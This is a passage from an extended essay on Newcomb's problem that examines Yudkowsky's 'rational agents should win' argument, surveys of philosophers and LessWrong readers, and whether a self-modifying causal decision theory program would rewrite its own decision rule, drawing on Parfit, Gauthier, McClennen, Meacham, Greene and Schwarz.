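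Rachel's argument is stronger if she describes Irene's options by bank balance alone, without mentioning types. The psychologist had made his deposits by Friday evening, before either woman acted, so on Monday they had different options. Irene could have $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 and took the smaller amount, while Rachel could have nothing or $1,000 and took the $1,000. This description is accurate however the psychologist decided whom to pay. It also supports taking the bill without assuming anything about what Rachel knows of her own character, because taking it is better with either set of options.

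Irene can accept all of this and still claim credit for her good menu, as Erica does, on the grounds that her refusal is evidence that she has it. On this point, she and Rachel remain in the standoff Lewis described.

Gallow's dialogue shows a problem with trying to settle the matter by giving Rachel and Irene the same opportunities and seeing who does better. Over many rounds with a 99% accurate psychologist, Rachel finds a full account once in a hundred times and averages $11,000. If Irene had the same accounts and always refused the bill, she would average $10,000, so Rachel would win. But the psychologist would then have correctly predicted Irene's refusal only once in a hundred times. Erica objects that this compares someone the predictor can predict with someone he can't. Later philosophers therefore looked for new problems in which a reliable predictor gives everyone the same opportunities.

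## Yudkowsky's Omega, January 2008

Yudkowsky posted a short essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, on the blog Overcoming Bias on 31 January 2008. In it he kept the original problem and attacked the idea that Rachel could miss a million dollars and still be the rational one. The essay contains hardly any mathematics, and most of its arguments take only a paragraph or two.

Yudkowsky's predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy. Omega sets down a transparent box A containing $1,000 and an opaque box B, then flies off. In the 100 games people have watched, everyone who took both boxes found box B empty, and everyone who took only box B found a million dollars in it. Omega has therefore predicted accurately for both groups, as EDT's calculation requires.

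The essay's central claim is "Rational agents should WIN." Yudkowsky used "winning" to mean getting whatever one values, which need not be money or anything selfish. People who care about others win when those others are happy. He thought people may revise their methods of choosing but should not revise their values to suit a method. The philosopher Vann McGee had argued that our utilities must have an upper limit, because an infinite series of bets can trap anyone with unlimited utilities in a sure loss. Yudkowsky replied that he values longer life without limit and would sooner drop McGee's rule than change what he wants. Changing his values to fit the rule would be like deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 so that two-boxing stops looking bad.

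### A predictor that ignores the reasoning

In an imaginary exchange near the start of the essay, a two-boxer complains that Omega rewards only people with irrational dispositions. Yudkowsky grants that a being could play unfairly, such as by paying people who have a particular gene. But he says Omega "just cares where we go, not how we got there", since it pays anyone it expects to take only box B, whether she follows EDT or her horoscope.

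A causal decision theorist can accept this description and still object. Gibbard and Harper spoke of a predictor who rewards predicted irrationality, and by their standard leaving the $1,000 behind is irrational, whatever a person's reasons. Omega can therefore ignore how people reason and still reward an irrational choice. To show that it doesn't, Yudkowsky would have to show that one-boxing is rational, which is the question in dispute.

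The argument does prevent followers of CDT from claiming that Omega has singled them out, as it would if it paid people for having a gene they lacked or fined people for believing in CDT. They lose the million only because of the choice Omega predicts they will make.

### Envying a choice

Yudkowsky's objection to Joyce's Rachel rests on part of his definition of rationality, that a rational person never ends up "envying someone else's mere choices". Such a person may envy someone's genes, because she cannot pick her own, but she can make any choice she likes. He therefore advises Rachel, "Just do the act you envy."

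This is good advice when the same act would bring both people the same result. A traveler who envies her colleague's cheaper ticket for the same train should have bought that ticket. But Rachel would have received nothing if she had chosen as Irene did.

Yudkowsky first writes that Rachel envies Irene "her choice, and only her choice", and in the next sentence that she wishes she had "a disposition to choose differently". Rachel's defense depends on distinguishing the choice from the disposition, so the envy principle counts against her only if they are the same thing. Yudkowsky later argued at length that they are, but in 2008 he assumed it.

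Yudkowsky also warns against explaining away other people's success. If the task is to decide whether to jump off a cliff, it would be silly to say that the people who stay at the top have an unfair advantage over the jumpers "by virtue of their unfair refusal to jump". He thinks calling one-boxers unfairly lucky is the same kind of mistake.

The cliff comparison fails on the point that matters to a causal decision theorist, which is whether the choice causes the outcome. A jumper would have lived if he had stayed at the top, but a two-boxer who had left the $1,000 would still have found box B empty. Both EDT and CDT imply that one should not jump, so the example cannot show which theory is right about Newcomb's problem.

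### Starting from the people who got rich

Yudkowsky also proposes starting with the agents who leave with a lot of money, working out which kinds of agent tend to leave with the most, and using the answer to decide what is reasonable. This reverses the usual order, in which philosophers start with an idea of the reasonable decision and then ask whether reasonable people get rich.

Lucky winners are not a serious problem for this method. The richest people in a town may all have won the lottery, but people who buy tickets lose money on average, so a study of which agents *tend* to get rich would give no reason to buy tickets.

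Differences in circumstances are harder to handle. As Bales's hair-color example showed, a researcher must first decide in what ways the people she compares have to be alike. She could compare all of Omega's players, or only players whose box B had the same contents, and the two comparisons favor opposite choices. She could not learn which comparison to use by watching more games.

So the proposal does not show that two-boxing is unreasonable. It does challenge anyone who favors a rule whose followers predictably do worse than others to explain why they do. Lewis and Joyce had each given an explanation.

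### A sick daughter and an asteroid

Yudkowsky suggests that two-boxing may be easy to recommend only while the money is imaginary. He asks the reader to suppose that her daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. Box A contains a serum with a 20% chance of curing it, and box B may contain one with a 95% chance. In a second example, an asteroid is heading for Earth. Box A contains a deflector that works 10% of the time, and box B may contain one that always works. He asks whether the reader would still insist on the reasonable choice, or would wish "with all your power" that taking only box B were reasonable.

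If Omega is 99% accurate, about 94% of the one-boxers' daughters will be cured. About 21% of the two-boxers' daughters will be, assuming the two serums work independently.

A causal decision theorist can make the one-boxer's position look just as bad. If box B is empty, a parent who takes only that box leaves behind the only serum in the room. A nurse who could see into both boxes would beg her to take both, whatever box B contained. The emergency makes each argument more vivid but adds no new reason for either choice. Not all readers reacted as Yudkowsky expected. One commenter under the essay wanted proof that Omega was reliable and, without it, would be more likely to take both boxes if the world were at stake.

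The size of the prizes could matter to someone who is unsure which theory is right. Carl Shulman (2013), in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, points out that even modest confidence in one-boxing might justify it, because the possible gain is so large. With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT values one-boxing $979,000 above two-boxing, while CDT values two-boxing $1,000 above one-boxing. Let q be a person's credence that EDT is right, and 1 − q her credence that CDT is. If she weights each theory's verdict by her credence in it, she should take one box when

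q × 979,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000

which holds whenever q is above about 0.1%.

Yudkowsky's emergencies weaken this argument because the smaller prize is no longer trivial. In the asteroid case, under EDT, the chance of saving the Earth is 99% for one-boxers and about 11% for two-boxers, a gap of 88 percentage points. Under CDT, taking both boxes adds at most 10 points. Someone who is nearly sure that box B is empty would need a credence in EDT of about 10% before she should leave box A behind, a hundred times more than in the case with money. The calculation also assumes that the two theories' values can be measured on a single scale, which a committed two-boxer may deny. A person can also take one box as a hedge without finding any fault in CDT.

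Yudkowsky also asks whether a two-boxer would want to spend an extra hour searching for an argument that one-boxing is rational, if she were confident that she would find one and then find box B full. He considers this an odd position to be in, because people normally use rationality to find out which choice is best, not to find a reason to believe that a particular choice is best.

A consistent follower of CDT is not in that odd position. She would gladly spend the hour becoming a one-boxer if Omega had not yet made its prediction, but not afterwards, just as Rachel would pay to become a refuser on Thursday but not on Monday. Once Omega has flown off, she would still be glad to discover that she was a one-boxer, but only because this would be evidence that the box contained the million dollars.

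### What "reasonable" means

In the essay, a causal decision theorist objects that nobody could reasonably take one box without believing that the choice affects what is inside. Yudkowsky replies that he does not need that belief and can "just… take only box B". He suspects that when people call a decision reasonable, they may only mean that it conforms to "our current ritual of cognition", the method of thinking they happen to use.

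Yudkowsky had expressed this idea before the essay. The LessWrong wiki's *Rationality is systematized winning* opens with a passage from *The Twelve Virtues of Rationality*, which he wrote in 2006. In that passage, he warns that someone who names "Bayesian decision theory" as the highest principle may have described that principle wrongly, and won't find the mistake by comparing the description with itself. In 2008 he applied this general warning to a particular theory.

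It is a weak argument against CDT. Two-boxers appeal to dominance rather than custom, and describing their argument as part of a ritual does not show an error in it. One could describe EDT's calculation the same way.

The suspicion is more useful as advice about intuitions. People get their sense of what is reasonable from ordinary life, and it may be a poor guide to a problem as odd as Newcomb's. But the same is true of the feeling that whoever has the most money must have chosen best, since people learned that from cases in which good choices produced the money.

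Yudkowsky draws a parallel with belief. He says that someone who keeps separate track of the "reasonable" belief and the belief that is probably true has gone wrong somewhere. This seems correct, but a two-boxer doesn't separate the two. She believes that box B is probably empty, and she is probably right. Yudkowsky needs a further argument to get from beliefs to acts, which the parallel does not provide.

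### Definition or evidence?

Each of these arguments relies on the winning criterion, which could be a definition, so that calling a choice rational just means that it wins, or a test, so that a theory's poor results are evidence that it is wrong. Yudkowsky's essay supports both readings. He calls the envy principle part of how he defines rationality, and he says that "rationality" is only his label for his beliefs about how to win. But he also treats it as a discovery that the laws of winning are mathematical.

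If the criterion that rational agents win is a definition, it is trivially true, and a causal decision theorist can accept it. She thinks that winning means getting everything one could have got, and that the two-boxer does so. Yudkowsky knows this reply, and tells readers to be suspicious whenever they define the winner as someone other than the agent "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". He counts winnings by the total at the end instead of by what the choice added. That way of counting is not part of the definition, so it needs separate support.

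The definition works better against other people Yudkowsky describes, who think that two-boxing is the reasonable move but happens to lose here, much as the logical Spock in *Star Trek* always loses to Captain Kirk. Someone who says this has admitted that another choice would serve her goals better, and it is hard to see what she still means by "reasonable". But neither Lewis nor Joyce admitted this.

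Yudkowsky uses the criterion to test his own views. He promises to throw out Bayesian methods, the rules of probability and expected utility that he otherwise recommends, if they ever earn systematically less than some alternative "in virtue of" the decisions they lead to. Causal decision theorists deny that Newcomb's problem meets this condition. They agree that two-boxers get less, but not that they get less because of what they decide. Applying the test therefore requires an account of when a difference in winnings is due to decisions alone. In 2008 Yudkowsky gave only examples, such as the contrast between Omega and a being that pays people for having certain genes.

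The result of the test also depends on which problems people face. Schwarz describes a scenario, Newcomb's Revenge, in which agents disposed to two-box do better than those disposed to one-box. He considers it no more far-fetched than the original, so nobody can say which disposition does better without more information about the world. He does not see why the Revenge should be more unfair than Newcomb's problem, though one-boxers might call it unfair.

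Finally, the test requires a rival theory. Yudkowsky quotes a common view that verbal arguments for one-boxing are easy to find, and that the hard part is developing a good decision theory that one-boxes without giving absurd results elsewhere. He says he has worked out such a theory, but writing it up would take a small book, which he has shelved. He adds that it would make a nice PhD thesis if someone would accept it as one. He concedes that without the book his essay is "not a knockdown criticism" of CDT.

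The concession matters because Yudkowsky's test compares a theory with a superior alternative, and his readers could not check whether his alternative was superior. EDT also takes one box, but he was not recommending EDT. He published an outline of his own theory in August 2009, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and the book-length version in 2010.

### Winning on average

In April 2009, in *Rationality is Systematized Winning*, Yudkowsky wrote that he might have to stop saying "Rationalists should win" because people misunderstood it. They seemed to think that anyone who declared himself a rationalist would at once acquire an invincible spirit and get everything he wanted without effort.

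He had meant to warn against a kind of self-deception in which a person keeps using the method she was taught while her losses pile up, and consoles herself that she behaved reasonably and that the universe is unfair. If an "irrational" competitor beats her "on a systematic and predictable basis", she should reconsider what she calls rational. The words "systematic" and "predictable" exclude single cases of bad luck. Omega was now right 99 times out of 100 instead of every time, so an occasional one-boxer would get nothing.

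Many commenters thought that this still confused actual with expected performance, and one described winning as "an outcome, not an action". They said that a rational agent chooses the act with the best expected result given what she knows, and may still lose.

A reply in the same discussion asked whether, in that case, someone with a lottery ticket should make herself believe that it will win, since this would raise her expected payoff. Another commenter explained the point with a bet on two dice that pays $100 if they add up to less than 5 and costs $10 if they add up to more than 5. Six of the 36 possible rolls win and 26 lose, so the bet has an expected value of about $9.44. A bettor who glimpses a six on one of the dice knows that she would lose $10. If she cared about her expectation itself, she would do well not to look, but she wants the money and her expectation is only a guide to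 getting it.

The commenters were right that good choices can turn out badly, but this gives two-boxers no excuse, since they lose predictably.

Another commenter proposed an Omega that puts $1 million in box B if and only if the player is irrational, and suspected a paradox like those Bertrand Russell found in set theory. If "rational" simply means "winning", this is a paradox, because a player who gets the million has won and is therefore rational, which means she should not have got it.

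Lewis had found the same kind of contradiction in a predictor who announces a reward for whatever EDT rejects. One can keep the definition coherent by answering that no such Omega is possible, but the paradox shows how much the definition assumes. Gibbard and Harper thought that a good enough predictor could reward irrationality, and a definition that rules this out does not refute them.

A commenter raised a further objection using the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver has an advantage if his opponent thinks he is crazy, so a rational driver whom others recognize as rational may lose. The commenter added that if other people's beliefs about you stay the same, you always gain by being more rational. A causal decision theorist compares one-boxers with two-boxers in the same way, holding Omega's prediction fixed, whereas Yudkowsky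 lets the prediction vary with the player.

Some readers wanted a weaker slogan. One thought the Newcomb example supported only the claim that whatever systematically loses is not rationality, and made an exception even to that for a being that purely rewards irrationality. A later LessWrong post, *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, calls the phrase "a bit of a trap". It argues that the slogan was a useful answer to people who imitated Spock, but that people tend to shorten "systematized winning" to "winning".

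Yudkowsky restated the idea in December 2023, in a passage that a commenter copied into the 2009 discussion. He wrote that how much a person is winning is a check on how rational she can claim to have been, and that anyone who says the winning strategy is not the most rational one should examine both her reasoning and what she means by her words. This is close to the evidential reading of the criterion. A causal decision theorist could follow this advice and answer that by "rational" she means the act that would cause the best results.

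### Who takes one box?

Yudkowsky described two-boxing as the dominant view in decision theory, and surveys support this for specialists. David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run the philosophy index PhilPapers, surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020. Shulman compared the 2009 answers with a 2012 survey of LessWrong readers. The 2020 figures for all philosophers come from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, and those for decision theorists come from a LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. The last column excludes respondents who did not choose a side.

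| Group | Respondents | One box | Two boxes | One-boxers among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18% | 16% | 53% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% | 40% |
| Decision theorists, 2009 | 31 | 26% | 61% | 30% |
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 1,183 | 61% | 7% | 90% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% | 44% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% | 22% |

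The apparent rise in one-boxing among philosophers between 2009 and 2020 comes from a change of method. The 2009 percentages include people who skipped the question or did not know the problem, while the 2020 figures leave out 714 such people. The 2020 survey also covered many more departments. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) corrected for both differences in *Philosophers on Philosophy* and found almost no change. One-boxing went from 21.3% to 20.1% and two-boxing from 31.4% to 31.2%. Yudkowsky and his colleagues published their main work on decision theory during those eleven years, with no visible effect on philosophers' answers.

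Decision theory specialists, who have thought about the problem most, favor two-boxing most strongly, which a causal decision theorist might find reassuring. Bourget and Chalmers advise caution. Studying decision theory may turn people into two-boxers, or two-boxers may be more inclined to study it, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also does not show that specialist opinion is reliable.

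One-boxers cite the same numbers as evidence against the experts. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" and ranks the fields of philosophy by how much money their members would win from the predictor. Only specialists in aesthetics (14 people) and in ancient Greek and Roman philosophy (17 people) leaned toward one box. The satirical dialogue *Newcomb University* mocks the same pattern. A visitor to a laboratory learns that children, animals and freshmen are safe from its special electrical outlets, and that only the experts in avoiding shocks get shocked, because they keep sticking their fingers in.

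The joke repeats the riches argument. Ranking philosophers by their winnings assumes that the choice that earns more is the better one, so the ranking cannot be independent evidence that the experts are mistaken.

Shulman, a one-boxer himself, wanted to know why LessWrong is the outlier in the table. In the 2009 survey, philosophers who believe in God tended to take one box, while atheists and those who think the mind is physical leaned toward two. LessWrong readers mostly share those last two views, so one would expect more of them to take two boxes.

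Shulman used a poll to test whether people choose one box as a hedge, since one-boxing is worth so much if it is right. He calls this a weak test. A majority of the respondents were at least 99% confident in one-boxing, and 77% were at least 80% confident, so most of them do not seem to have been torn between two theories.

He also suspected that readers had heard only one side, since nearly every post about decision theory on the site argued for one-boxing or assumed it. He thought that opinion might shift if academic decision theorists came to argue for two-boxing. One commenter attributed the difference to Yudkowsky, whose essay had introduced many of these readers to the problem. Another thought that people who find his way of thinking natural are more likely to stay on the site. If either is right, the judgments of the 726 one-boxers in the 2012 survey are far from independent.

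The surveys also record answers without reasons. One reader who replied to Shulman would take one box because the problem bored him and he would not risk a million dollars for an extra thousand. Another reader asked what he would do if box B might hold only $1,500, chose both boxes, and then changed his mind. Most of Martin Gardner's correspondents also favored one box in the 1970s, before Yudkowsky proposed his criterion.

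Shulman thought influence explained only part of the difference. He guessed that new philosophy graduate students might move toward one-boxing if they read computer scientists' work on programs that can inspect each other's code. He doubted that this would bring them to LessWrong's nine-to-one majority, but he thought people's intuitions could change when they asked which decision algorithm it would be rational to program into a machine.

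## The machine that can rewrite its own decision rule

A machine that can edit its own code can replace the decision algorithm its programmers chose. Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that a machine running CDT would do this if it expected to face Newcomb's problem, because CDT's calculation favors the change. This argument seems to offer a way out of Lewis's standoff. The riches argument persuades only people who already doubt CDT, but if CDT recommends its own replacement, two-boxers cannot object that their critics have assumed a rival theory.

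### An edit worth $999,000

In Yudkowsky's example, Omega scans the machine's program at 7 a.m. and the program chooses at 8. Suppose that at 6 a.m. the program runs CDT, knows about the coming scan and choice, and can rewrite any part of its code. To keep the figures simple, suppose also that Omega always predicts correctly.

If the program leaves its code alone, it will take both boxes at 8. Omega will discover this at 7 and leave box B empty, so the program will get $1,000. If the program rewrites itself to take only box B, Omega will discover that instead, and the program will get $1,000,000. The edit is worth $999,000. With a 99% accurate Omega, it is worth $979,000, which is the most that Rachel should have paid on Thursday to become a refuser.

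This calculation uses only causes and effects. The edit changes the code, the code determines what Omega finds at 7, and Omega decides whether to fill box B based on what it finds. At 6 a.m. the causal and evidential formulas therefore give the same result. Under both, the edit has the higher expected value whenever Omega's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is also the threshold for one-boxing under EDT in the original problem.

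The program can't gain an extra $1,000 by looking like a one-boxer at 7 and taking both boxes at 8, because Omega reads all of its code. For the same reason, adding the line "take only box B at 8 a.m." is not enough if the program keeps CDT for everything else, including decisions about further edits. At 7:30, after the scan, it would calculate that deleting the line gains $1,000 and delete it. Omega would foresee this at 7 and leave box B empty. To get the million, the program must also change how it decides about later edits, so that it leaves the line in place.

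People can do something similar, with more trouble, by precommitting, which means binding themselves in advance to a later choice. Someone who expects to meet Omega could sign a contract that requires her to pay a friend $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Taking the extra $1,000 would then leave her $1,000 worse off, so even a follower of CDT would take one box. In a passage that Greene quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares call relying on improvised precommitments "inelegant, expensive, and impractical". A program that can edit itself avoids most of the trouble, but it still has to anticipate the problem.

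### Reena and Gloria

Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively consistent if it does not wish it had a different decision rule. The definition applies even to a program without feelings, which is reflectively inconsistent if it uses its own rule to compare decision rules and ranks a different one higher. A CDT agent fails this test at 6 a.m. because it calculates that a different rule would earn it $999,000 more.

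The failure involves no contradiction, because the agent makes a different choice at each time. At 6 a.m. it chooses what code Omega will find, and at 8 a.m. it chooses whether to leave $1,000 behind. Rachel, who used CDT both times, could consistently pay for the treatment on Thursday and take the bill on Monday. A failure of reflective consistency also does not always count against a rule. If a billionaire paid a fortune to any program that chose its options in alphabetical order, nearly every other rule would recommend switching to that one. Yudkowsky therefore limits his claims to problems whose payoffs depend only on what an agent chooses or would choose.

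Even if CDT is the correct theory of rational choice, though, the failure matters in practice to someone building a machine. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, an essay that grew out of attempts to explain MIRI's research to outsiders, claims that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. If so, the builder can't predict the machine's later behavior by studying CDT alone, because she also needs to know what decision rule the machine will adopt instead.

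Yudkowsky explores this question with two characters, Reena and Gloria. Reena can bind herself to a later choice. If she hears at 6 a.m. that Omega will scan her at 7, she resolves to take only box B, and at 8 she does. Gloria doesn't need to bind herself beforehand. She takes only box B even if she first hears of Omega when it offers her the boxes.

Reena and Gloria both get the million when there is enough warning, but otherwise Reena has no chance to resolve anything before the scan. In the LessWrong discussion *Is causal decision theory plus self modification enough*, one reader suggests that a self-modifying CDT agent could handle most such situations. Another agrees, provided the agent has "the foresight to self-modify" before Omega scans it.

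Reena could protect herself against surprises by resolving now, without waiting to hear about each predictor, that in any problem she meets she will do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. From then on she would seem to behave exactly as Gloria does. Yudkowsky writes that Reena "reflectively reduces to Gloria".

### Scans that came before the edit

Whether Reena turns into Gloria depends on what she would want to bind herself to do. Suppose Omega read her code at 5 a.m., an hour before she could change it. Omega worked out from the old code what edit she would make at 6, and from that what she would do at 8. It has already filled box B or left it empty.

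Reena still uses CDT when she rewrites her decision rule at 6 a.m. Nothing she writes then can change what Omega read at 5, so, as in the original problem, taking both boxes from that Omega gets her $1,000 more, whatever box B holds. She therefore includes an exception in her new rule, to take both boxes whenever the scan came before the edit.

LessWrong writers call the resulting program "son of CDT". As Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes it, the new program takes one box if Omega examined the new program itself. It takes both if Omega examined the CDT program that wrote it and predicted the new program from that. With a perfect predictor, the results are:

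| Program | Omega read the code at 5 a.m. | Omega read the code at 7 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, never edited | Two boxes, $1,000 | Two boxes, $1,000 |
| Son of CDT, written at 6 a.m. | Two boxes, $1,000 | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Gloria | One box, $1,000,000 | One box, $1,000,000 |

So Reena behaves like Gloria only toward predictions that Omega bases on her code after 6 a.m., and like any other causal decision theorist toward predictions based on her earlier code. Yudkowsky is more careful in his paper's abstract than in his remark about Reena. He claims there only that a causal decision-maker will choose to imitate his theory "on a large class of problems", and the 5 a.m. scan falls outside that class.

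A one-boxer may call the exception a blunder, because if Reena had been going to leave it out, Omega would have foreseen this at 5 and filled the box. That is true, but it repeats the original argument for one-boxing, with the edit at 6 in place of the choice at 8. A follower of CDT has no more reason to accept it at 6 than at 8. The argument from self-modification therefore doesn't resolve the standoff for predictions made before the edit.

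The exception gains Reena only $1,000, so she would give it up if she could not tell early scans from late ones. Suppose her new rule has to treat every scan alike, and let q be the probability that the scan is still to come. One-boxing gains $999,000 if the scan is still to come and loses $1,000 if it is already over. The one-boxing rule is better when

q × 999,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000

which holds whenever q is above 0.1%. A program that could never find out when Omega scanned it would therefore usually behave like Gloria. But Omega may announce the time, and Reena would want the exception in case it does.

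Arbital adds that any further programs the son of CDT writes will keep the same cut-off. The son of CDT chooses as though its decisions controlled every prediction based on a scan of its code after 6 a.m. If it wrote a successor with a cut-off of 9 a.m., the successor would take both boxes from an Omega that scanned at 7 a.m., and lose $999,000. A successor with a cut-off of 4 a.m. would leave $1,000 behind after a scan at 5 a.m., and the son of CDT would see no gain in that.

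That makes the son of CDT reflectively consistent, just as Gloria is. Reflective consistency therefore counts against plain CDT but gives no reason to prefer Gloria's rule to the dated one. A defender of Gloria can still make the riches argument by pointing to the payoffs in the table, or object that the cut-off is arbitrary. The objection has some force, since it is not obvious why a rule of rational choice should depend on when a program first gained access to its code. A causal decision theorist can answer that 6 a.m. was the earliest moment at which Reena's edit could affect anything.

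Abram Demski's later work on self-modifying agents does not build this cut-off into the theory. In *Understanding Trust*, he asks whether a whole agent design "tiles", meaning roughly that an agent with that design would pass it on when it modifies itself or builds a successor. His formalism does not assume that a modification affects only the future. That assumption is part of the description of a particular decision problem, and it led Reena to write her exception.

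### When to judge a plan

In the 1980s, philosophers were asking a version of this question about people, which was whether a disposition that is rational to acquire is also rational to act on.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined himself facing a robber who threatens to kill his children unless he opens a safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short while, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain from carrying them out. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does under its influence is not. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

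Yudkowsky quotes another of Parfit's cases, in which a man's car has broken down in the desert. He promises a passing driver a large reward for taking him home, but he cannot lie convincingly and always does what is best for himself. Once he is home, paying would only cost him money. The driver can see that he will not pay and leaves him there. A man who reliably kept his promises would have got a ride. Like Reena at 6 a.m., the stranded man would do well to change his disposition before anyone predicts what he will do. Parfit could accept this and still deny that self-interest gives the man a reason to pay when he gets home.

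David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), took the opposite view. He held that a disposition is rational if a person who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other, and that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational. Greene restates the idea as a rule about plans. If following a plan maximizes expected utility at some earlier time, then one should perform the acts it includes when the time comes.

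Gauthier's rule does not specify which earlier time counts. The best plan is to take one box if the agent plans before Omega makes its prediction, but both boxes if it plans afterward. The rule therefore gives no answer to Newcomb's problem until someone picks a time, which is the same difficulty Reena had with the 5 a.m. scan.

In 1993 Gauthier weakened his view, holding that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves a person better off than if she had never committed to it. The man from the desert should still pay, because getting home and paying is better than dying of thirst. Tom, the man with the bomb in Chappell's example, should not blow himself up when his threat fails, because he would have been better off never making the threat. Greene objects that people who follow the weaker rule lose the advantages of making convincing threats.

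In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen answered the question of timing by using the moment when the person actually made up her mind. His "resolute chooser" sees that a plan is best, resolves to follow it, and later does so even if recalculating would lead her to choose something else. She is much like Reena and has the same weakness. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, people first hear of the prediction when Omega offers them the boxes, so a resolute chooser has not yet resolved to do anything and takes both.

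Christopher Meacham's proposal of 2010 does not require anyone to have resolved anything. He asks what a person would have bound herself to do if she had chosen a "comprehensive strategy", which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face. She evaluates strategies with her initial credences, the degrees of belief she would have before seeing any evidence. In Greene's account, the value of a strategy S is

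CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × u(w)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w, u(w) is the utility of a world, and ic(w : S) is the initial credence that w is the actual world, on the supposition that the person follows S. The colon leaves open whether to read this supposition causally or evidentially.

Greene thinks both readings have problems. The evidential reading makes never smoking look good in the smoker's lesion case, where a hidden condition causes both cancer and a taste for smoking but smoking itself is harmless. Greene therefore prefers the causal reading, but then the best strategy for Newcomb's problem depends on whether the prediction has been made. In his example, a predictor makes it at noon on 1 July 2017, and a person with no evidence does not know what day it is. If the predictor is nearly perfect, she should choose a one-boxing strategy only if she gives a probability of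 at least 0.1% to the prediction not having been made yet. Reena faced this threshold when she could not date the scans. Greene doubts that anyone can say what probabilities a person without evidence should give to dates.

Greene's own experiment, which varies the decision theory rather than the act, favors one-boxing theories in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. But it too has a cut-off, since it starts from the point at which a person could have adopted a theory. If the prediction was made before she was born, no theory she adopts can affect it. Greene says an experiment with such predictions would measure something else, such as how well an "agent generator" works. So if Omega predicted a machine's choice from its designers' plans, before the machine existed, Greene's test would not favor one-boxing theories. Gloria would still take one box, so even someone who judges decision theories by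 their success, as Yudkowsky wanted, need not endorse all of her choices.

### Acting on a good commitment

Causal decision theorists do not object to commitment itself. In his blog entry *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that a person who can commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But he says that committing would turn her future self into "an automaton that is sure to one-box". When the boxes arrive, this future self carries out the plan instead of deciding based on what she then knows and wants. On this view, the value of committing does not determine what an uncommitted person, who still has a decision to make, should choose.

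Schwarz wrote the entry after teaching Newcomb's problem to undergraduates. Few of the one-boxers in his class reasoned as EDT does. They argued instead that committing to one-boxing would make the million likely to be in the box. After some discussion, many agreed that the same argument supports taking one box even when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. The argument from commitment is therefore separate from the evidential one, and people seem to find it natural without having read Yudkowsky.

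Schwarz's description suits a program with the line "take only box B at 8 a.m." better than it suits the son of CDT. The son of CDT still has a general rule, and at 8 a.m. it uses this rule to compare its options, taking account of when Omega made the scan. It follows instructions that an earlier program wrote, but the original CDT program also followed instructions that its programmers wrote. If following code makes a program an automaton, both are automata. The difference between deciding and executing a plan is clearer for a person who has made herself unable to choose otherwise than for a machine that has replaced its decision rule.

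The causal decision theorist can make her case without the automaton, using only the point that Richard Chappell made with Joe and the threat-ignoring pill: a disposition worth acquiring can lead to irrational acts. Parfit's robber is another example. In the same 2010 LessWrong post, Chappell traced Yudkowsky's method to Gauthier and added simpler cases. In one, someone pays people for sincerely believing the conclusions of bad arguments, which makes gullibility profitable without making the arguments any better.

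A one-boxer can accept that these examples refute Gauthier's general rule and still defend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The drugged father's ravings serve only to show the robber that threats are useless, and any other strange behavior would have worked as well. In Newcomb's problem, however, Omega predicts the one-boxer's act itself, so she cannot have the rewarded disposition and reliably do something else. This connects the disposition and the act more closely, but it does not make the act a cause of the reward, which the causal decision theorist requires.

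Schwarz also gives an example in which the best plan and the best act differ. If you go through a door on the left, you get $7. On the right are a black box and a white box, and you must take exactly one of them. A psychologist has worked out which box you would take if you went right, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. Suppose you are sure you will go left and have no idea which box you would take on the right. The plan to go right and take the black box is then worth $5 to you, because the $10 is equally likely to be in either box. The plan to go right and take the white box is also worth $5, so the best plan is to go left for $7. Yet if the psychologist is reliable, the act of going right is worth $10, since the money will be in whichever box you take.

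In this example, a person who follows the best plan loses $3 by doing so. This counts against rules that rank plans by their causal effects after the prediction. It does not affect Gloria, whose choices do not depend on when the psychologist made the prediction. She can settle on the black box, expect the psychologist to have foreseen that choice, and go right.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offered a different defense in 2004, which blames bad results on an agent's inability to bind itself rather than on its way of choosing. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one after another. Each slice is worth eating, whatever she does about the rest, but she will lose Paradise if she eats infinitely many. If Eve could commit at the start to stopping after some large number, she would do so and stay in Paradise. One could defend a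 CDT program in the same way if it had no chance to edit itself before Omega's scan.

Greene, drawing on Meacham, replies that the available acts are part of what defines a decision problem. A version in which Eve can bind herself is therefore a different problem, and doing well in it does not excuse a bad result in the original. He thinks that people who care only about the effects of acts have nothing to excuse and should accept that rational choosers sometimes end up worse off. That is the more honest defense of CDT, and it is close to what Lewis and Rachel said.

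The two sides may also be answering different questions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes Yudkowsky and Soares as judging whether a *pattern* of behavior is rational by how good it is for the agent. He judges the single choice, so he can call two-boxing rational while granting that one-boxers get the million. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes calling the theories that came out of LessWrong "commitment theory," on the grounds that they answer a different question from CDT and EDT.

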